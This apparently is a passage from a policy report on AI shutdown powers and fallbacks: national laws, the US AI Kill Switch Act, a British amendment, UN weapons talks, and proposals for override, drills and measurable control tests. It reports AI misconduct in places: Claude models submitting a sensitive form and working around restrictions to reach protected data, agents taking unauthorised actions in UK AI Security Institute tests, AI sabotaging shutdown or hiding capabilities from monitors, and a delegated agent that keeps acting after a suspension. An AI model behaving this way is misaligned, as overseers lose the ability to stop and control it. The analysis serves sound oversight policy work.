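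No public authority can switch off an AI system directly. National regulators can order a company to fix or withdraw a risky system, but they may give it up to 15 working days to comply. The Act specifies in detail who must notify whom, but Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows faster action. The head of any central government agency may ask developers, providers or users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a hospital might receive an urgent request when its software doesn't have one. The law also doesn't specify which agency should act, so two agencies could ask for different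 things.

The "good cause" exception might cover a hospital that would endanger patients by shutting down. If Korean officials read it that way, the law would take some account of the harm from stopping, but the hospital would have to make its case during the emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only the power to order an end to a violation once an investigation has been done.

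Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly correct, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require its suspension. During a transition period of 12 to 18 months, the AI authority may also act on systems that were already in use when the law took effect if they pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

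China's 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate human companions require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that addresses what to preserve during a stop. A similar duty would help a military inquiry, since an abrupt power cut can destroy the logs that show why a system misbehaved.

### Proposals that count the harm of stopping

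California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every copy under their control. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would do so. Before a full shutdown, they would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires an organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. This puts the duty on operators, who, unlike most model developers, know what depends on the system. A written policy is only a first step towards a fallback that staff have practised.

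Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off one user or all users, and shut the system down entirely.

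The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The text on the U.S. House of Representatives website lists four kinds:

- The AI or someone else sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
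- The AI pursues a goal that nobody intended, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which came days before the bill and made it urgent, began inside an OpenAI test and used an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that attack.

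When writing the general rules, the department must consider a graduated set of measures, including slower operation, the loss of one capability and a move to a backup or earlier version. It must also consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. That duty doesn't clearly apply to an emergency order, which only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A secretary could argue that a full shutdown of a dangerous model was proportionate without having checked which hospitals used it. Repeating the infrastructure requirement in the clause on emergency orders would make clear that it applies to them too.

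A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first formal review ended. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The hospitals and dispatch centres that lost the service could not appeal under the bill, though the company would have to notify users where practicable.

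Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that barely met the $500 million threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the model, so even the smaller maximum penalty is more than it would make by ignoring the rules.

The bill could also give AI suppliers a power that the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, said it feared the company might have. The posted text has no express exception for models on classified networks, so read literally, it could require a supplier to keep a means of stopping copies that the military runs on its own computers. The department could avoid this by defining the covered systems more narrowly, or by giving control to the military host instead of the supplier.

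As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could then act before anyone dies, but would have to rely on a prediction that may be wrong.

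### The British proposal

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister switch off an AI system or the data centre that hosts it. Eleven MPs supported the amendment. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the minister could act if the AI posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. The government did not endorse the plan.

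The proposal covers several matters that the other texts omit. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Before restarting, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring. The proposal also covers the computers on which a model runs, and Perez found no law in force that does so.

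Switching off a whole data centre could take down both the AI and its fallback, because the same building may host a hospital's records or an ambulance service's maps. Isolating the AI's own servers would do much less damage, if the operator has kept them separate. A British order couldn't stop a model running abroad. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. By September, members of the House of Lords were calling for similar emergency powers.

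The government instead tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Inspections could supply the evidence needed for a decision to stop a system, but stopping it would require a separate power.

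### What the UN talks agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that includes the rules on self-deactivating mines. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. A commander can set much the same limits before launch, but they don't guarantee that a person can call off an attack.

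The experts later reached consensus on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether those would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A review conference in Geneva took up the question and ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for the experts to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference adopted no rule on human control or deactivation.

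About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week.

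The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It called the conference a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

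The mine rules show that states can agree on precise deactivation standards under this convention. A similar standard for drones would be harder to write, because a drone that shuts down in flight comes down with its warhead. Negotiators could require a time limit and a way to make the warhead safe, and inspectors could test both before a state fielded the weapon. Verifying from outside how the software chooses its targets would be much harder, since a later update could change the software.

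## Proposals for structuring override and fallback

Like the delegates who argued about weapons in Geneva, hospitals, dispatch rooms and AI companies have to settle who may stop a system that other people depend on. The Red Cross wants a person to be able to stop an attack, while the Pentagon wants nobody outside the armed forces to be able to interrupt an operation. Anthropic wants suppliers to be free to rule out uses they consider unsafe. Some American lawmakers and researchers want public officials to have an emergency switch, and Perez wants essential services to be able to run without AI.

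### A person who can call off the attack

In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) called human supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". It now proposes a treaty that would go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict (ICRC, 2026). For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the targets, duration, area and surroundings of their use, and require that people be able to supervise them, intervene in time and deactivate them. Where necessary, a weapon could destroy or neutralise itself instead.

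That last provision makes the proposal less absolute than it sounds, since a jammed drone can't receive a stop command but can still stop on a timer. The ICRC also accepts some weapons that fire by themselves. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* (2026) reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit in the ICRC's legal department, says warships' missile defences have operated autonomously for decades, far from civilians, and comply with the laws of war.

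In August the ICRC also recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A fuel depot can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but it isn't military by nature. This rule would forbid a drone from searching for propane tanks, as the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did, even if a commander had set a strict time limit and a small search area.

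The United States and Russia reply that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Only those two countries, Israel, North Korea and Belarus opposed negotiating new rules in October's UN vote. In Geneva the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, while campaigners wanted a one-year treaty mandate. They argue in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that states should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. The evidence on dependence supports their concern about timing, because an army that has given up its alternatives would lose more from a new restriction.

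A more practical objection is that a person who can stop an attack may not do so. Keating argues that keeping a human in the loop doesn't remove the risks of AI in war, and the experiments on automation bias partly support him. People can make the same mistake without a machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

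Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, with AI flagging contradictions in what they are told. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing. His story is weak evidence for human judgement, since he had every advantage and still got it wrong. But treating these settings differently makes sense, and it comes close to the ICRC's distinction between a ship's gun and a weapon that targets people.

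Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that designers may have to slow weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene. It also argues that earlier decisions can't replace control while the weapon is in use. This approach could work for a drone looking for lorries, which can wait half a minute for an operator's answer, but not for Phalanx, a ship's missile-defence gun whose crew must make most of their decisions before an attack. Anyone who accepts ships' missile defences has to accept earlier decisions as a substitute in at least that case.

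### Who may interrupt an army's AI

The Pentagon argues that because its officers answer for an operation, no supplier should be able to interrupt it. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would ever hold a veto. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC lawyer, has made a related point for a different purpose. Clubic quotes her as saying that nobody can hold a machine responsible for breaking the law, and reports her view that the commander answers for the legality of each use of force. If the commander is responsible, it would be odd to let a company shut the system off.

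The Pentagon wants its own means of switching off military AI. An American-led declaration, which 47 states had endorsed by November 2023, commits governments to being able to deactivate military AI that behaves in unintended ways. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, urges defence programmes to prove they can do this under stress.

Giving the armed forces the only off switch is a problem because they may not know when to use it. Perez compares organisations that use AI with airlines. An airline doesn't build its aircraft, but it has its own engineers and flight data, and independent investigators examine accidents. Organisations that use AI can't inspect a model in the same way, and they rely mostly on what its developer tells them. The Pentagon can answer that it tests each version before use, and that courts and Congress can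 check its conduct. But testing can miss rare faults, and courts usually act after the event.

Anthropic's case for setting limits rests partly on that difference in knowledge. It kept its restriction on lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for it. On 9 October it published more evidence of unreliability, which Eurasia Review summarises. Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world effects, but that its training methods weren't yet robust enough on their own.

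Critics object that a company would overrule officials who answer to voters, and would do so without seeing the situation those officials face. Suppliers also make money when people use their models, so they could just as easily set limits that are too loose. Perez sees this as a general problem, because the company that knows a model best also has the most to gain from keeping it running.

Anthropic replies that it never had a switch. Its restrictions were contract terms, and it couldn't see or stop what the military did with a delivered copy. A crane maker that states a maximum load is very different from one that can halt the crane during a lift, because a buyer can plan around a stated limit before signing. This comparison applies only to the weapons restriction. Anthropic defended its ban on mass domestic surveillance mainly by arguing that the law had fallen behind, and a reliability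 test can't settle whether it has.

### An emergency order from the government

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down its AI after a serious incident. Perez would go further and let the responsible agency act before serious and imminent harm occurs. The agency could also give orders to the companies that run the computers and connections an AI agent uses.

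Perez would require every company involved to agree to a shutdown plan before the agent goes into use, because shutting an agent down at any single point may not fully stop it. After the model is stopped, other software may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the operator shuts down the server that runs the agent's program, someone can start the program elsewhere. Cutting the power doesn't recall messages or payments the agent has already sent.

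Voluntary cooperation is a poor substitute for such a plan. When the Conficker worm began infecting computers in November 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI worldwide before they need it, mainly by controlling the specialised chips that AI runs on. They rate 35 tools for readiness and see no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments or imposing controls at data centres. Eight of the tools, including chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce the rules, lack even a working prototype. None of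 the 35 is designed to keep a hospital or dispatch room running during the halt.

The switch could do more harm than the AI, because a mistaken or forged order could take a model away from every user at once. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that governments would need far more intrusive measures once dangerous systems had spread, and that even those might fail.

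Perez would limit the power through the terms of each order. An order would have to give reasons, name the activity to be stopped and spare other users as far as possible. It would also state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that a company had met them. The order would expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and companies could get a prompt review.

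The government's June 2026 directive to Anthropic had few of these features. Officials pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but published no specific security finding, while Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known. The company asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", rather than rejecting government blocks altogether. The models returned to use after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, a condition for restarting that the two sides improvised.

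Requiring a shutdown order to include reasons and an expiry date mostly helps the company and its later users. An ambulance service that loses its software suffers the worst damage in the first few hours, before any review ends. The useful protections for that service are an order narrow enough to exclude it and a fallback that works immediately.

### Services that can run without the AI

Perez would make hospitals, banks and utilities legally responsible for keeping essential services going when their AI stops. They would only have to meet a defined minimum, such as being able to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. Rules for each sector would set that minimum. American rules on hospital records, the power grid and banking already cover emergencies and recovery, but he found none that requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI.

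Under the duty, equipment that an AI agent controls would need a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present could use. Organisations would have to keep copies of essential records offline, out of the agent's reach, and test whether they could restore them. The authority that orders shutdowns would need a plan for working without AI, in case it relied on the model it was about to stop.

Sharma and Pursiainen reach a similar position starting from engineering standards. They would accept high autonomy in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. They say this requires substantial spending on simulators, exercises and experience for operators.

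In their own example of an electricity grid, a rule that people must be able to take over would ban the automation that balances the load. Perez's duty avoids this if "without AI" allows simpler machines. A controller with fixed rules can act as the fallback for one that learns. Phalanx, for example, hits missiles without machine learning.

Cost is harder to avoid, because a service that must keep enough staff to work without AI loses part of the savings that made the AI attractive. A poor rural hospital might not buy the software, and its patients would lose any benefit from it. A low staffing minimum reduces the cost but means that some people will get worse care during an outage.

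### Where the proposals conflict

The table compares the five positions. The third column involves some inference, because few of the backers address doubt directly.

| Proposal | Who holds the switch | What happens in doubt | What its backers fear most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons | The people using the weapon | The weapon stops or stays within preset limits | An attack nobody can call off |
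| Military control | Commanders and operators | They decide, and the default is to continue | An outsider interrupting a battle |
| Supplier limits | The user, within limits agreed beforehand | The user leaves out unproven uses | A model doing a lethal job badly |
| Emergency orders | A public official, through companies | The system runs until an order comes | A dangerous system nobody can stop |
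| Duty to sustain services | Whoever holds it already | Stopping does less harm | Losing the service along with the AI |

Some of the conflicts are smaller than they appear in public arguments. A government could accept supplier limits in a contract, give commanders sole control during operations and still require every headquarters to practise working without the model. The serious conflict is between military control and emergency orders, because a homeland security secretary who could shut down a model on a classified network would have the kind of outside veto that the Pentagon rejects.

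The proposals also differ on what should happen when nobody acts. Perez discusses chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their permission. An AI that had escaped its operators would stop when that permission expired. This design may suit a company training an experimental model, but a dispatch room could lose its software because somebody forgot a renewal. As the earlier stopping rule implies, stopping a system when in doubt is reasonable only where the fallback is good.

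Nobody has a convincing plan for human takeover at machine speed, so most of the proposals rely on limits that people set beforehand. Perez adds a useful one, delaying the point at which an action becomes irreversible. A bank could hold an AI agent's transfer before settling it, and an office could keep deleted files recoverable. An intelligence unit could hold a report that a chatbot helped write until a second analyst had checked its sources. That check might have caught the false claim about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. Perez would make exceptions where delay is itself dangerous, as it clearly would be in missile defence.

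An off switch can be more dangerous than having none, depending largely on how many people lose service when somebody uses it. A sailor who wrongly stops a gun exposes one ship, so the control should be easy to reach. Stopping a widely used model should require more evidence, stronger authentication and a second person's agreement, because an official's mistake could affect thousands of organisations.

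### A measurable test of control

Eurasia Review proposes a standard that could apply regardless of who controls the off switch. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain serious unauthorised actions by an AI system within the time the mission requires. If they can't, control has failed for that operation, whether or not anyone can prove that the system intended to defy them.

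One proposal gives the example of a military logistics system. An operator finds bad data and suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments, and the screen confirms the suspension. But another software agent, to which the AI had delegated part of the job, keeps changing shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them. A test that checked only the main screen would have recorded a successful stop. The proposal therefore requires records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions, stored where the AI can't alter them.

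If those records show that the system exceeded its authority, it has crossed a boundary, even if people contained it. If nobody could contain it in time, control has failed. If the records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified, and the organisation should reduce the system's permissions and switch to a safer mode it has already tested. It would not have to declare the AI out of control for that reason alone.

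This rule has a weakness in war. An enemy who could corrupt the records might make a ship's missile defence battery reduce its own permissions during an attack. The battery's safer mode would therefore still have to let it shoot, for example only at fast objects heading directly for the ship.

Program offices would measure how long it takes to withdraw authority from every part of the system, and would have to report the slow cases as well as the average. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds, and 99 test stops take two seconds each while one takes a minute. The average is 2.6 seconds, well within the deadline, even though one stop missed it by 50 seconds. Even if all 100 stops met the deadline, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent.

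The right deadline also varies. In July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents, and it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, but the institute found no resulting harm, so an hour was fast enough, though a deadline that long would be useless for a weapon. The proposal is an opinion piece, and no armed force has published results from using it, but a program office could measure what it proposes.

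### Drills with the AI switched off

The same approach can test a fallback. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential work without the AI, so that dependence on the system never makes it impractical to withdraw. It doesn't specify how to design the drills, but London's ambulance outages suggest a sensible order. The first drill would take place on a quiet day, with extra staff and a date announced in advance. Later drills would take place at busier times, and eventually without warning.

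Running a shutdown drill at peak load is risky because a failed drill could hurt real callers. A dispatch centre could switch off the AI at a quarter of its desks during a busy hour and give those desks their normal share of calls. The other desks could take over if a queue formed. The centre could then test the whole room at once in a simulator, using recorded calls.

The service should time the handover from the moment the AI fails, since staff may take several minutes to notice. The maximum handover time should depend on how many people would be waiting by the end. The minimum level of service should be a measurable result for the public, such as the share of urgent calls that staff answer within a minute, rather than an instruction to "switch to manual procedures".

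Individual practice also matters, because a shift can pass a drill while its newest members only watch. A service could let people work unsupervised only if they have recently practised working without the AI. Two hours of practice every three months would take up about 0.5 per cent of a full-time worker's year.

Restarting needs its own conditions. The service should know what failed, or at least have ruled out the most dangerous causes, and staff should have entered the records they made during the outage. A named person should then decide whether to return the system to use, because a system that starts up again may still have the same fault.

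### A call centre loses its AI at the busiest hour

All the numbers in this example are assumed. An emergency call centre receives 200 calls an hour at its peak, 60 of them life-threatening. Its AI triage tool listens to each call, suggests how urgent it is and fills in the form. A call takes a call-taker four minutes with the tool and six without it, so sixteen call-takers can handle 240 calls an hour with the tool but only 160 without it. If the tool fails, six more call-takers can arrive an hour later.

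In an unprepared centre, nobody answers calls for the first 15 minutes while staff work out what to do. They then take callers in order. In a practised centre, the handover takes three minutes, and staff then spend one minute with each new caller checking whether a life is at risk. They stay on the line with urgent callers for another five minutes and promise the others a callback, which also takes five minutes. Call volume stays at its peak throughout.

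| | Unprepared centre | Practised centre |
|---|---|---|
| Callers waiting when staff start answering | 50 | 10 |
| Callers waiting after an hour | 80, on the line | 58, for a callback |
| Wait for an urgent caller who rings at that point | About 22 minutes | Usually under a minute |
| Further time to clear the backlog | 4 hours | About 2½ hours |

Both centres have the same number of people, but the practised one does better because its staff start sooner and find the urgent calls first. Each hour, questioning 200 callers takes 200 minutes of staff time, and finishing the 60 urgent calls takes another 300. Sixteen people have 960 minutes an hour, so they can do both and spend the remaining time on callbacks.

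The one-minute check is also the main danger because it can miss urgent calls. If it misses one in 20, three people an hour with life-threatening problems will join the callback list, where the wait reaches about 21 minutes. That is nearly as bad as the queue in the unprepared centre. Drills should therefore measure how many urgent calls staff miss as well as how fast they answer. Staff can limit the harm by telling callers to ring again at once if the patient gets worse.

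The calculation also gives a minimum number of staff. The essential work takes 500 staff-minutes an hour, and eight people working without a pause can provide only 480. A centre that had used its AI to cut the shift from sixteen to eight would fail however well it trained them. Nine would be just enough if calls arrived evenly, but they come in bunches, so the real minimum would be higher.

If the AI comes back after an hour, the centre could first run it silently while call-takers make their own decisions and a supervisor compares them with the AI's. Half an hour of this would cover about 30 urgent calls. If the AI now misses one urgent call in 10, the comparison has a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one miss. If it misses one in 50, the chance is only about 45 per cent, so call-takers should keep checking its decisions for the rest of the shift. They also need to enter the callback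 list before relying on the AI again, because until then those 58 people are recorded only on paper.
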